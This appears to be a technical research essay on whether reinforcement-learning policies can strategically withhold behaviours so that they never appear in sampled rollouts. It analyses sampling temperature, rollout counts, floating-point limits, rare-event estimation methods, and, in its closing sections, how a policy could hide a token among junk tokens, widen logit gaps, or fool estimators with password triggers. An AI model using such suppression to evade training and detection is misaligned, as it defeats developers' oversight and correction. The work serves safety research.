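Language models usually don't get this kind of feedback. Yang and colleagues describe text generation as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. Each new token deterministically produces the next state, and the reward is typically zero until the output is finished. A wrong token and a right one therefore both just extend the text, and nothing shows which was progress unless partial progress is also rewarded. Without that feedback, remembering failed combinations only avoids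 repeating them, which halves the average number of attempts.

Unlike a random agent, a capable model gets most steps of a long task right by itself, and a withheld behaviour may require only one or two departures from what it would normally do. But randomness continues to affect the steps after those departures. If noise spoils 1% of steps, a 100-step task has no spoiled steps 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task has none about once in 23,000 attempts.

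### Mixing in uniform noise

A simple way to give every token some probability is to replace a small share of the policy's draws with completely random ones. With 1% noise and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the new probability of a token is

p′ = 0.99 · p + 0.01/100,000

Every token now has a probability of at least 10⁻⁷, however strongly the policy suppresses it. But if a behaviour needs five particular tokens in a row that the policy would never produce, the noise must supply all five, which has a probability of 10⁻³⁵. An output of 1,000 tokens also contains about ten random tokens on average, most of them nonsense in context.

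At the fork, this noise raises the probability of the single-fork token from 10⁻⁸ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and that of the thousand routes together to about 10⁻⁴. It slightly lowers the probability of the eight-step behaviour, because random draws sometimes replace the policy's own 10% choices. The noise also affects the rest of the output. If the single-fork behaviour needs another 500 tokens and any randomly drawn token spoils it, only 0.7% of continuations avoid this. The complete behaviour then has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, lower than without noise. The noise lowers this probability whenever the continuation is longer than about 240 tokens.

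A lower noise rate is gentler, but there is a limit to what it can achieve. For an output of L tokens and a vocabulary of V, a small noise rate ε adds about ε/V to the probability of a withheld token with original probability q. It also spoils a share of about ε · L of the outputs that would have shown the behaviour anyway. The gain exceeds the loss only if

q < 1/(V · L)

With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 1,000 in the output, the threshold is 10⁻⁸. If the withheld token's probability is at or above that, no rate of uniform noise applied throughout the output would make the single-fork behaviour more common. This assumes that every other random token prevents the behaviour, though models can sometimes recover from one. If the withheld token were much rarer, at 10⁻²⁰ for instance, noise would make the behaviour vastly more likely, but its probability would still be tiny.

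Commenters on Greenblatt's post about countermeasures discussed the same gap between making a behaviour possible and making it likely. One wrote that adding randomness isn't enough to explore well, because a high-entropy approach takes a very long time to find useful strategies in complex domains. The commenter proposed a training method that prevents mode collapse, in which a policy settles on one way of earning reward and drops the others. A policy that kept using a broad range of rewarding strategies would leave a strategy untried only because its expected value was low.

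The person replying accepted this for an infinite amount of data but not for a realistic amount. Adding a small weight on a uniform distribution over tokens easily gives all good actions some probability, much as older systems that learned Atari games did with their actions. Training needs a substantial probability of trying good strategies, which is a much stronger requirement. The commenter answered that they had meant something more complex than avoiding mode collapse in this literal sense, but found it hard to state precisely. The arithmetic supports the objection, since a floor of 10⁻⁷ under every token meets the literal requirement but still leaves a five-token behaviour at 10⁻³⁵.

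### Heating tokens and flattening whole outputs

Another idea is to flatten the probabilities of complete outputs instead of single tokens. This is different from raising the temperature. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that lowering the temperature is the same as sharpening the probabilities of complete outputs. They study the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one. Values of α above 1 sharpen the distribution, and values below 1 flatten it. The matching token temperature is 1/α, so α = 1/2 corresponds to T = 2.

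The difference lies in when the rescaling happens. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets it out in a short proof. Sampling each token at temperature T gives a complete output y the probability

π(y)^(1/T) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₘ)

where Zₜ is the sum, over all tokens that could come at step t, of their probabilities raised to the power 1/T. The power distribution has the same numerator but divides every output by one shared constant. The two distributions agree only if the product of the Zs is the same for every output, which almost never happens because each Zₜ depends on the text so far.

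At T = 2, the normalising constant Zₜ is 1 where the next token is certain and 10 where 100 tokens are equally probable. Applying this temperature to each token therefore favours outputs that contain predictable passages, compared with flattening the distribution over whole outputs, which favours behaviours that can take many different forms.

Karan and Du illustrate the sharpening case with outputs of two tokens. One output begins with *a* and has a weight of 0.40, and two begin with *b* and have weights of 0.25 each, for a total of 0.50. Squaring the weight of each whole output makes *a* the more probable first token, with 0.160 against 0.125 for *b*. Squaring the first token's weight, as lowering the temperature does, favours *b*, with 0.250 against 0.160 for *a*. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) construct a similar case in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, with one concentrated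 completion against many improbable ones.

The same weights show what happens with heat:

| First token | Original share | Each token heated to T = 2 | Whole outputs flattened with α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (one continuation) | 44% | 47% | 39% |
| b (two continuations) | 56% | 53% | 61% |

Heating each token moves a towards an even split, while flattening whole outputs makes it less probable than before. The effect is much larger with more continuations. Suppose there are a million equally probable ordinary outputs, all with the same token at the fork, and the single-fork behaviour is one output with a probability of 10⁻⁸. Heating each token to T = 2 raises the behaviour's probability to 10⁻⁴, as before. Flattening whole outputs raises it only to 10⁻⁷, because the million ordinary outputs gain as well. A real model also has far more nonsensical outputs than sensible ones, and flattening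 would give them most of the probability. Flattening whole outputs is therefore usually worse than heating tokens for finding one narrow behaviour.

Sharpening has practical uses, though. In a toy example from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a model asked for 2 + 2 guesses 60% of the time and plans its answer 40% of the time. Sampling each token at temperature 0.25 raises the share of guesses to about 84%. Sharpening the distribution over whole outputs also accounts for how probable the text after each choice is, so it can favour planning.

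Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, because the shared constant is a sum over every possible output. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program starts from one output, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything from there. It then keeps either the old or the new version, with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the power distribution and how likely the model was to propose it. After enough repetitions, the outputs follow the power distribution. To reduce computation, the program builds the text in blocks, repeating the process for each one. With this method, the starting models came close to versions trained with GRPO on a mathematics benchmark and sometimes beat them on programming problems.

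The same algorithm could in principle flatten a distribution, but it wouldn't find a withheld behaviour any sooner. With α = 1/2 and rewrites drawn from the unaltered policy, the program would always accept an output 100 million times rarer than the current one. It would then reject a return to ordinary text 9,999 times out of 10,000. The rare output gains its larger share because the program stays on it for a long time. But the policy still has to propose it first, which takes at least 100 million rewrites on average. Drawing the rewrites at a higher temperature would shorten the wait, but that gain would come from the ordinary temperature setting.

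Sharpening mostly makes a model more reliable at what it already does. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Karan and Du's sharpening method raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on 500 mathematics problems from 71.1% to 73.5%. But over eight attempts per problem, it solved 400 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Sharpening solved only two problems that ordinary sampling did not, while ordinary sampling solved ten that sharpening did not. On harder competition problems, sharpening brought no consistent gain.

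### Branching instead of drawing

If a behaviour depends on the choice of one token, a program can try the alternatives one by one instead of relying on random sampling. Wang and Zhou did a simple version of this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024), taking each of the most probable first tokens and continuing greedily from it. Some of these continuations contained step-by-step reasoning that was missing from the fully greedy answer.

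Branching depends on a token's rank, not its probability. If the single-fork token comes first in the output and ranks second, trying the top ten first tokens in order reaches it on the second attempt, whether its probability is 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻²⁰. The program deviates at only one position, so it doesn't damage the rest of the output. For the thousand-route behaviour, any route ranked in the top ten would do. A policy can counter branching by ranking the token lower, or by returning to its usual behaviour after the forced token. For example, a model might begin to describe a security flaw and then dismiss it as a mistake.

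A fork later in the output takes more computation to find, but the search is still feasible. Trying the nine best alternatives at every position in a 500-token greedy output, and continuing greedily each time, produces 4,500 outputs. These include every behaviour that needs one departure to a token ranked in the top ten. Two departures require about 10 million outputs, and eight require more than 10²⁴. If the eight positions were known and each had only two options, as in the eight-step behaviour, 256 outputs would be enough. Branching is therefore practical for finding one fork, but not many, unless something shows where they are.

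### Finding the forks

Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. It is defined as −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits, and is zero when one token is certain and about 3.3 when ten tokens are equally probable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* summarises earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that the effect of reinforcement learning is concentrated on a small number of high-entropy tokens.

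The paper's own measurements support this. The team compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version of it trained by GRPO and marked the 10% of positions where the two models' next-token distributions differed most. When one marked and one unmarked position are picked at random, the starting model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, is higher at the marked one about 95% of the time. Knowing how far into the response a position came barely helped identify the marked ones.

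These models weren't withholding anything, however, and entropy would be a poor guide to a policy that was. Each fork in the eight-step behaviour is a choice between 10% and 90%, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits and would stand out from predictable text. A single fork between 10⁻⁸ and nearly 1 has an entropy of about 0.0000003 bits, so the policy looks as certain there as when it finishes a common word. A search that branches only where entropy is high would examine the forks of the eight-step behaviour and skip the single fork, even though the latter is far easier to exploit once found.

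### How many choices separate a trained model from its starting point

The main experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, published in October 2026, measures how concentrated the decisive choices are in practice. It used 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with 16 attempts per problem. The starting model was correct in 10.0% of attempts, and the version trained by reinforcement learning was correct in 19.3%.

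The team then built a hybrid called RL-Replace. Both models read the same text at every step, and the program compares their most probable next tokens. It samples from the starting model if these agree and uses the trained model's token if they differ. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the hybrid reached 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On an easier set of problems, the hybrid recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

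Every response by the hybrid began with "Alright", as the trained model's answers usually do. When the team made the starting model begin with that word and then continue on its own, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain. This resembles the single-fork behaviour, since one token changes the whole answer. But the team knew which word to use because they already had the trained model. Extending the opening to "Alright, I" lowered the score to 11.6%, though repeated runs of the starting model alone varied by about two points.

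The later choices contributed more, adding another 5.2 percentage points. To test whether the benefit came only from committing to a definite token at these positions, the team used the starting model's own top choice there instead. Accuracy was then 14.7%, so most of the additional gain required the trained model's particular choices. Fixed rules didn't reproduce the gain either. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but making the starting model write "Wait" at preset places lowered its accuracy to 4.5%, or to 0.3% after an "Alright" opening.

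The starting model is unlikely to make all of what the paper's subtitle calls "a few decisions" by chance. The team examined 38 successful hybrid responses to problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. These contained 9,099 replacements that changed the text, or about 240 per response. Even if the starting model had a 50% chance of making each choice, it would make all 240 only about once in 10⁷² attempts.

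That figure greatly overstates how hard the problems are to solve. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes to content words, including paraphrases, and many of them were probably unnecessary. With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Many different texts lead to a correct answer, so the model doesn't have to reproduce any particular one. In this respect, ordinary mathematical reasoning is more like the thousand-route behaviour than a combination lock.

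On a small set of the hardest problems, the team replaced the trained model's tokens with random candidates from the starting model at the same positions. None of the 480 responses was correct, compared with 3 of 480 with the trained model's tokens. The difference is too small to prove much, and the team treats it as qualitative. Together with the failure of the fixed rules, it suggests that adding randomness at the right positions does not solve the harder problem of choosing the right token.

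## How small near-zero is, and how many samples it takes

The second premise is that a behaviour will almost certainly not appear in the rollouts if its probability stays far below one divided by the number of rollouts. In exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, so "unreachable" can only mean that developers shouldn't expect to see the behaviour in the number of rollouts they run. Running more rollouts enlarges the effective support, even if the policy stays the same.

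### Three divided by p

If a behaviour has probability p per rollout, setting its chance of appearing at least once, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, to 95% and solving for N gives

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Probability per rollout | Rollouts for a 50% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
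| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 690,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 69 million | 300 million | 460 million |

If a behaviour has a small probability p per rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1/p rollouts is about 63%. If N rollouts contain no example of the behaviour, its probability is below about 3/N at the 95% confidence level, so 10,000 rollouts without an example rule out only probabilities above about 0.03%.

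In a training run, p differs between prompts and changes as the policy changes. If rollout i has a small probability pᵢ of showing the behaviour, the chance of at least one example is about 1 − exp(−Σpᵢ), which depends on the sum of the probabilities. Ten rollouts at 10% each give roughly the same chance as a million at 10⁻⁶. A behaviour that is extremely rare on almost every prompt can therefore still appear on a few prompts where it is only weakly suppressed.

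### What a training run could expect to meet

The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run described in *DeepSeek-R1* produced about 5.3 million rollouts. Two runs published in 2026 were smaller. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* trained Qwen3-4B for 460 steps to reach the version it studied, with 128 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, for a total of about 471,000 rollouts. *Knowing When to Ask*, a paper on training language models to use tools, reports 500 steps with 256 prompts per step and 5 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 640,000.

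| Run | Total rollouts | Probability that gives a 95% chance of one example in the whole run | Rollouts per group | Probability that gives a 95% chance in one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 16 | 17% |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 640,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 45% |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 471,000 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 31% |

The figures for the whole run apply only to a behaviour that could appear under any prompt. A behaviour that helps with only one question would need a probability of about 11% per rollout to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's roughly 26 rollouts for that question. The tool-use run generated five rollouts for each of three quarters of its 170,000 prompts and none for the rest.

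A policy that withholds a behaviour needs a stricter threshold. To have a 95% chance of avoiding the behaviour in all 5.3 million rollouts, it must keep the probability below about 10⁻⁸. That is nearly 60 times lower than the level at which the behaviour would probably appear. Between the two levels, whether it appears depends largely on chance.

For a behaviour that depends on one token, these levels correspond to logit gaps of about 18.5 and 14.4. Ten times as many rollouts raise both figures by only 2.3, because the probability falls exponentially as the gap grows. An increase of 6.9 in the gap would cancel out the benefit of a run a thousand times larger than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, if the model's architecture allows an increase that large.

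A policy has more chances to produce a withheld token in a longer rollout. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later 65,536. If the token could start the behaviour at any of 1,000 positions, the policy would have to keep the token's probability below about 10⁻¹¹ at each of them, which requires a gap of about 25.

Temperature can move a behaviour across these thresholds. The withheld token in the earlier example, with a gap of 18 and 100,000 junk tokens below it, would have an 8% chance of appearing in 5.3 million draws at T = 1. At T = 2 it would appear about 120 times in the same number of draws, but 82% of the draws at that position would be junk. The arithmetic in the second premise is therefore correct, but its p is the probability under the sampling settings that developers use.

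### Where computer arithmetic runs out

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so some probabilities that are positive in theory are exactly zero in practice. Programs usually compute softmax by subtracting the largest logit from every logit and then taking exponentials. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the exponential rounds to zero when the gap divided by the temperature exceeds about 104. In the 16-bit half-precision format the limit is about 17, so the token with a gap of 18 would have a probability of zero at T = 1.

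The random numbers used for sampling impose a tighter limit than 32-bit softmax does. *Sampling in Floating Point (1/3)* (2022) explains that neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are 2⁻²⁴ apart, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A generator that uses 24 random bits can return only about 16 million different values.

One way to sample is to give each token a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 equal in length to its probability, and choose the token whose stretch contains a random number. A token with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ has a stretch about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring values that the random number can take. There is roughly a one in four chance that one of these values lies inside the stretch, in which case the token comes up about four times too often, and otherwise it never comes up.

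Another method, the Gumbel-max trick, adds an independent random number to each logit and picks the token with the largest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution exactly, it picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. A program can compute a Gumbel number from a uniform random number U as −ln(−ln U). With 24 random bits, U can't get closer to 1 than 2⁻²⁴, so the added noise never exceeds about 16.6. A token with a gap of 18 can then be picked only if the top token also gets unusually low noise, so it comes up about one-twelfth as often as it should. A token with a gap of 22 should come up once in 3.6 billion draws but in practice never would.

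JAX, a numerical computing library, uses the Gumbel-max trick to sample tokens. According to its documentation, 32-bit sampling in the default "low" mode is biased for events with a probability below about 10⁻⁷. A "high" mode lowers this limit to about 10⁻¹⁴ but roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling. In PyTorch, another widely used library, the multinomial function divides each probability by an exponentially distributed random number and returns the token with the largest result, as described in the forum post *Strange behavior with torch.multinomial and seeding of the random generator*. This is mathematically equivalent to the Gumbel-max trick, so its accuracy for rare tokens depends on how finely the random number generator resolves very small exponential values. The inference engine vLLM has an option for 64-bit Gumbel noise, which is off by default.

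These limits apply to single draws. The eight-step behaviour from the previous section has a total probability of 10⁻⁸, but each of its choices has a probability of 10%, so every sampler handles it correctly. A single token with a probability of 10⁻⁸ is below JAX's default limit. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's usually draws too few samples for the limits to matter. In a much larger run, or for a token that could appear at thousands of positions, more rollouts might never produce a token that the softmax formula predicts they would. Raising the temperature helps with this too, because it shrinks the gap between logits before the program adds the noise.

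### Measuring probabilities without waiting for an example

Developers can calculate the probability of a whole text without sampling it. They run the model once over the prompt and the text, then add the logarithms of the text's token probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this method to measure how likely Anthropic's Claude models were to give specific harmful answers. The method works for probabilities of almost any size, but it covers only one wording. A behaviour may have many wordings, so the result is a lower bound on its probability.

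When a behaviour can be worded in many ways, researchers usually start by counting how often it appears in sampled answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. A judge model classified each answer as harmful or not.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
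|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Errors by the judge could account for some of this. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model always refused. The 17.9% result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is more accurate than this, at least on that model's refusals, because an error rate of 1 in 50,000 would be enough to produce all of it. Judging errors alone don't explain the large differences between models as easily.

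Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed. Instead of sampling from the policy π, a program samples from another distribution q that shows the behaviour more often, and then corrects for the difference:

p ≈ (1/N) · Σ h(yᵢ) · π(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here h is 1 if output yᵢ shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose a behaviour consists of one output that has a probability of 10⁻⁸ under π and 10% under q. Of 100 samples from q, about ten will show it, each with a weight of 10⁻⁷. Their weights sum to 10⁻⁶, and dividing by 100 gives 10⁻⁸, the correct probability. Sampling directly from π would take 300 million rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one example.

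Angell and colleagues obtained q by altering the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They found a direction in these activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and partly removed it, which made the model refuse less often. Text from a heavily altered model can be very improbable under the original one, which makes the weights erratic. They therefore also mixed the two models' probabilities at each step and switched back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They searched over these settings and chose the combination expected to give the most stable estimates.

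The method matched the results of direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. Some estimates were far smaller, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Direct counting could not confirm this estimate, because 10,000 samples give little information about probabilities below 10⁻⁴. Importance sampling can also greatly underestimate p when q rarely produces the outputs that contribute most to it.

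Rewording a request could greatly change these probabilities. Another model wrote 25 paraphrases of each request, and one paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated probability from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.15%, a factor of 300 million. In the example with 100,000 junk tokens, changing the temperature alone could make the withheld token at most 1,500 times as common. Varying the prompts may therefore bring out some behaviours much more effectively than varying the temperature, though it would help less against a policy that recognises the task in any wording.

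### Interpolating towards a less careful model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a second model but avoid the weights. They took Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" version of it, from which the direction associated with refusal had been removed. At each step, their program mixes the logits of the two models:

z(α) = α · z(original) + (1 − α) · z(abliterated)

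The program samples from the original model at α = 1, from the altered model at α = 0, and from a mixture of the two in between. The mixture's rate of compliance with a harmful request was measured at values of α where compliance was fairly common. Below a rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate was nearly linear in α, so the line was extended to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

This can work because, at a single fork, mixing logits mixes the log odds in the same proportions. If the odds of a behaviour are 1 to 1 in the altered model and 1 to 10⁸ in the original, they are 1 to 100 at α = 0.25 and 1 to 10,000 at α = 0.5. A few hundred rollouts at small values of α are enough to estimate the slope of the log odds against α. When a behaviour needs several choices in a row, the line bends, because the probability of each choice levels off as it approaches 100%. A straight line fitted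 where the behaviour is common would then be too shallow and overestimate the behaviour's probability in the original model.

In this example, α = 0.5 has the same effect at the fork as sampling the original model at T = 2. But a higher temperature would add noise at every position, whereas mixing changes only the positions where the two models' logits differ.

They tested the method, Logit Path Extrapolation, on requests that the original model had not complied with in 100 rollouts. The goal was to predict which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 rollouts. The method matched the accuracy of direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. It also beat importance sampling, though in that comparison the samples came from the fully altered model, without the tuned mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used. The factor of 30 applies to separating the two groups of requests,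 so it doesn't show that each estimated probability is equally accurate.

### Climbing towards a rare output

A second model isn't needed if outputs can be scored by how close they are to the rare behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from statistical physics that samples from a tilted distribution. The tilt multiplies each output's probability by exp(−λφ), where φ is the output's score and λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. The method draws samples at several values of λ, using much the same rewriting procedure as Karan and Du's sharpening method, and combines the results to recover the original probabilities.

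They tried this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is hard to read. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than those samples could show. In the extreme tail, doubling the number of steps changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so only their order of magnitude is likely to be right. Some of the hardest texts to read were long repetitions of a syllable, which the model gave a fairly high probability of continuing once the repetition had started.

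Readability changes gradually as the text changes, so the program can move towards a rare value in small steps. It can't do this when the reward is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for everything else, because all failed attempts get the same score. Dorman and colleagues write that such cases need a smoother substitute score, which brings back the combination-lock problem.

### Rare prompts instead of rare outputs

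The chance that a behaviour appears in a training run also depends on how its probability varies between prompts. Jones and colleagues studied the prompts in large collections that were most likely to produce a certain harmful output. They gave each prompt the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that it produces that output. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 prompts and used it to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000.

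For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The researchers also found that a large set of prompts could be likely to produce a harmful answer even when no single prompt was, as the sum of the pᵢ implies.

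Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random prompt makes a model output a particular target token. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt was the only source of randomness. They had one, two or four layers, and the targets had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts of each of eight types. The estimation methods could use only about 65,000 runs, so direct sampling would nearly always have missed the target.

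Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for prompts likely to produce the target. Two others, called activation extrapolation, fitted a probability distribution to the model's logits or activations and calculated how often that distribution would produce the target. One of these split each sampled activation into two parts and treated the parts as independent. Recombining the parts from n samples gave n² artificial ones, so 65,000 real samples became more than 4 billion. Importance sampling was the most accurate overall, followed by this splitting method. The simpler form of extrapolation barely improved on a constant guess.

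In theory, activation extrapolation has the advantage of needing no example of the behaviour. Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, whose post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* illustrates the advantage with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is computationally infeasible, so any method that relies on examples fails. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

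### Policies that hide on purpose

Direct counting has confirmed probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ in language models in ordinary use. Wu and Hilton confirmed values near 10⁻⁹, but only in tiny models and for single tokens. The much smaller estimates for models like Phi-4 remain unconfirmed. Most of the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues counted would be easy to find in a training run, since a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁴ under every prompt would appear more than 500 times in 5.3 million rollouts. Safety training had made these answers rare, but not nearly rare enough to go unsampled in reinforcement learning. But none of these models was trying to keep its behaviour out of the samples, so the results don't show how low a strategic policy could push the probability of a behaviour.

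A strategic policy could also make the estimates wrong. Suppose it can carry out an attack by two routes, with probabilities of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹². If removing the refusal direction makes only the second route common, importance sampling will converge on about 10⁻¹², which is 10,000 times too low. The samples would give consistent results, so the estimate would look reliable. Mixing logits has the same weakness, because the line is fitted to the behaviour that the altered model shows. If the altered model doesn't show the behaviour either, neither method can measure it.

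The judge may also miss harmful behaviour if a misaligned system is strong enough, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge. In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that the most revealing prompts follow the same trend as slightly less revealing ones. A policy that acts differently only after a secret password would break that trend, and nothing in the smaller sample would show it.

ARC proposes low probability estimation partly to detect deceptively aligned models, which behave well only when they appear to be in training. Activation extrapolation would suit this purpose best, because it might work even when nobody can find an input that triggers the bad behaviour. So far it has worked only on single tokens in small models. Because it fits a distribution to ordinary activations, it could also miss a mechanism that none of the sampled inputs activates.

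Calculating the probability of a known text is the hardest method for a model to manipulate, because the calculation uses the same logits that the policy samples from. But developers who already have the text, or an altered model that produces it, could also train the original model directly on that text.

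## How far a policy can suppress a behaviour on purpose

The third premise is that, at every usable sampling setting, a strategic policy can keep a behaviour's probability far below one divided by the number of rollouts. This requires the model to be able to compute probabilities that low and to recognise nearly every situation in which the behaviour could earn a reward.

### The logit gap a policy needs

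If the withheld token's logit is g below the top token's, its odds against the top token at temperature T are exp(−g/T). To keep these odds below d, the policy needs a gap of at least

g = T · ln(1/d)

| Odds against the top token | Gap needed at T = 1 | At T = 1.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 13.8 | 20.7 | 27.6 |
| One in a billion | 20.7 | 31.1 | 41.4 |
| One in a trillion | 27.6 | 41.4 | 55.3 |

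The token's probability is lower still, because the rest of the vocabulary also has some probability. A policy with a gap of 20.7 gives the token odds of one in a billion at T = 1 but about one in 32,000 at T = 2. Doubling the temperature doubles the gap needed for the same odds, so keeping them at one in a billion at T = 2 takes a gap of 41.4.

### What limits the gap

A language model's last layer outputs a vector h. Each token i has a learned vector wᵢ, and its logit is the dot product wᵢ · h. The gap between the logits of the top token and the withheld token is therefore (w_top − w_withheld) · h, which can't exceed the length of w_top − w_withheld times the length of h.

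Many models normalise h first, which limits its length. RMSNorm, a common method, divides h by the root mean square of its components and then multiplies each component by a learned factor. As an illustration, if h has 4,096 components and all the factors are 1, the normalised h has length 64. If the two token vectors differ by a vector of length 1, the gap can't exceed 64. Further training can raise this limit by lengthening the token vectors or increasing the factors.

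The vector h has a few thousand components but determines about 100,000 logits, so the network can't set each logit independently. Lowering one token's logit also tends to lower those of tokens with similar vectors, such as the same word with a capital letter. This does little harm at positions where ordinary text wouldn't use those tokens.

Some models have an explicit limit. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, describes a soft cap on the final logits:

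logit ← 30 · tanh(logit/30)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so every logit lies between −30 and 30 and the gap between any two is below 60. The lowest possible odds are therefore about 10⁻²⁶ at T = 1 and 10⁻¹³ at T = 2.

The cap mostly affects very large logits. Logits of 10.8 and −10.8 are still 20.7 apart after capping, and logits of 25.4 and −25.4 are 41.4 apart. A model with this cap could keep a token's odds below one in a billion at any temperature up to about 2.9. In La Rosa's tests, models failed most word problems at temperatures well below that.

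### Hiding a token among the junk

A gap far smaller than these limits is enough to withhold a token. The policy can give it the same logit as the thousands of tokens that would make no sense at that position, or a slightly lower one. Any temperature high enough to produce the withheld token often will then produce nonsensical tokens far more often.

Suppose developers accept a 0.1% chance of junk at each position, which leaves about 61% of 500-token outputs free of it. If there are 100,000 equally probable junk tokens, and the withheld token is no more probable than any one of them, its probability is at most 10⁻⁸. This limit holds at every temperature that keeps the junk within 0.1%, whatever the logit gap. A policy with about that probability of producing the behaviour has a 95% chance of never producing it in 5.3 million rollouts, the size of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. If developers accepted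 1% junk, the withheld token's probability could reach 10⁻⁷, but only 0.7% of 500-token outputs would be free of junk. A small top-k wouldn't help either, because it removes low-ranked tokens, including the withheld one.

If the token could start the behaviour at any of 1,000 positions, the policy must keep the token's probability at or below the lower limit of 10⁻¹¹ at each position, as calculated earlier. The token must then be 1,000 times less probable than a typical junk token, which requires an additional gap of about 10 at T = 1.5.

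### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

The penalty for drifting from a reference model might seem to stop a policy from dropping behaviours that the reference model shows, but it barely resists. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the policy π with the reference π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The sum runs over all outputs y. Suppose the reference model shows a behaviour with probability q, and the policy drops it completely but keeps the other outputs in the same proportions. Each remaining output becomes 1/(1 − q) times as probable, so every logarithm in the sum equals −ln(1 − q). The average is then

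KL = −ln(1 − q)

| How often the reference model shows the behaviour | KL divergence after dropping it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 2.3 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

If the penalty has a weight of 0.01, eliminating a behaviour that the reference model produces 30% of the time lowers the reward by 0.0036, while a correct answer might raise it by 1. Reducing the behaviour's probability from one in a billion to zero adds almost nothing to the penalty.

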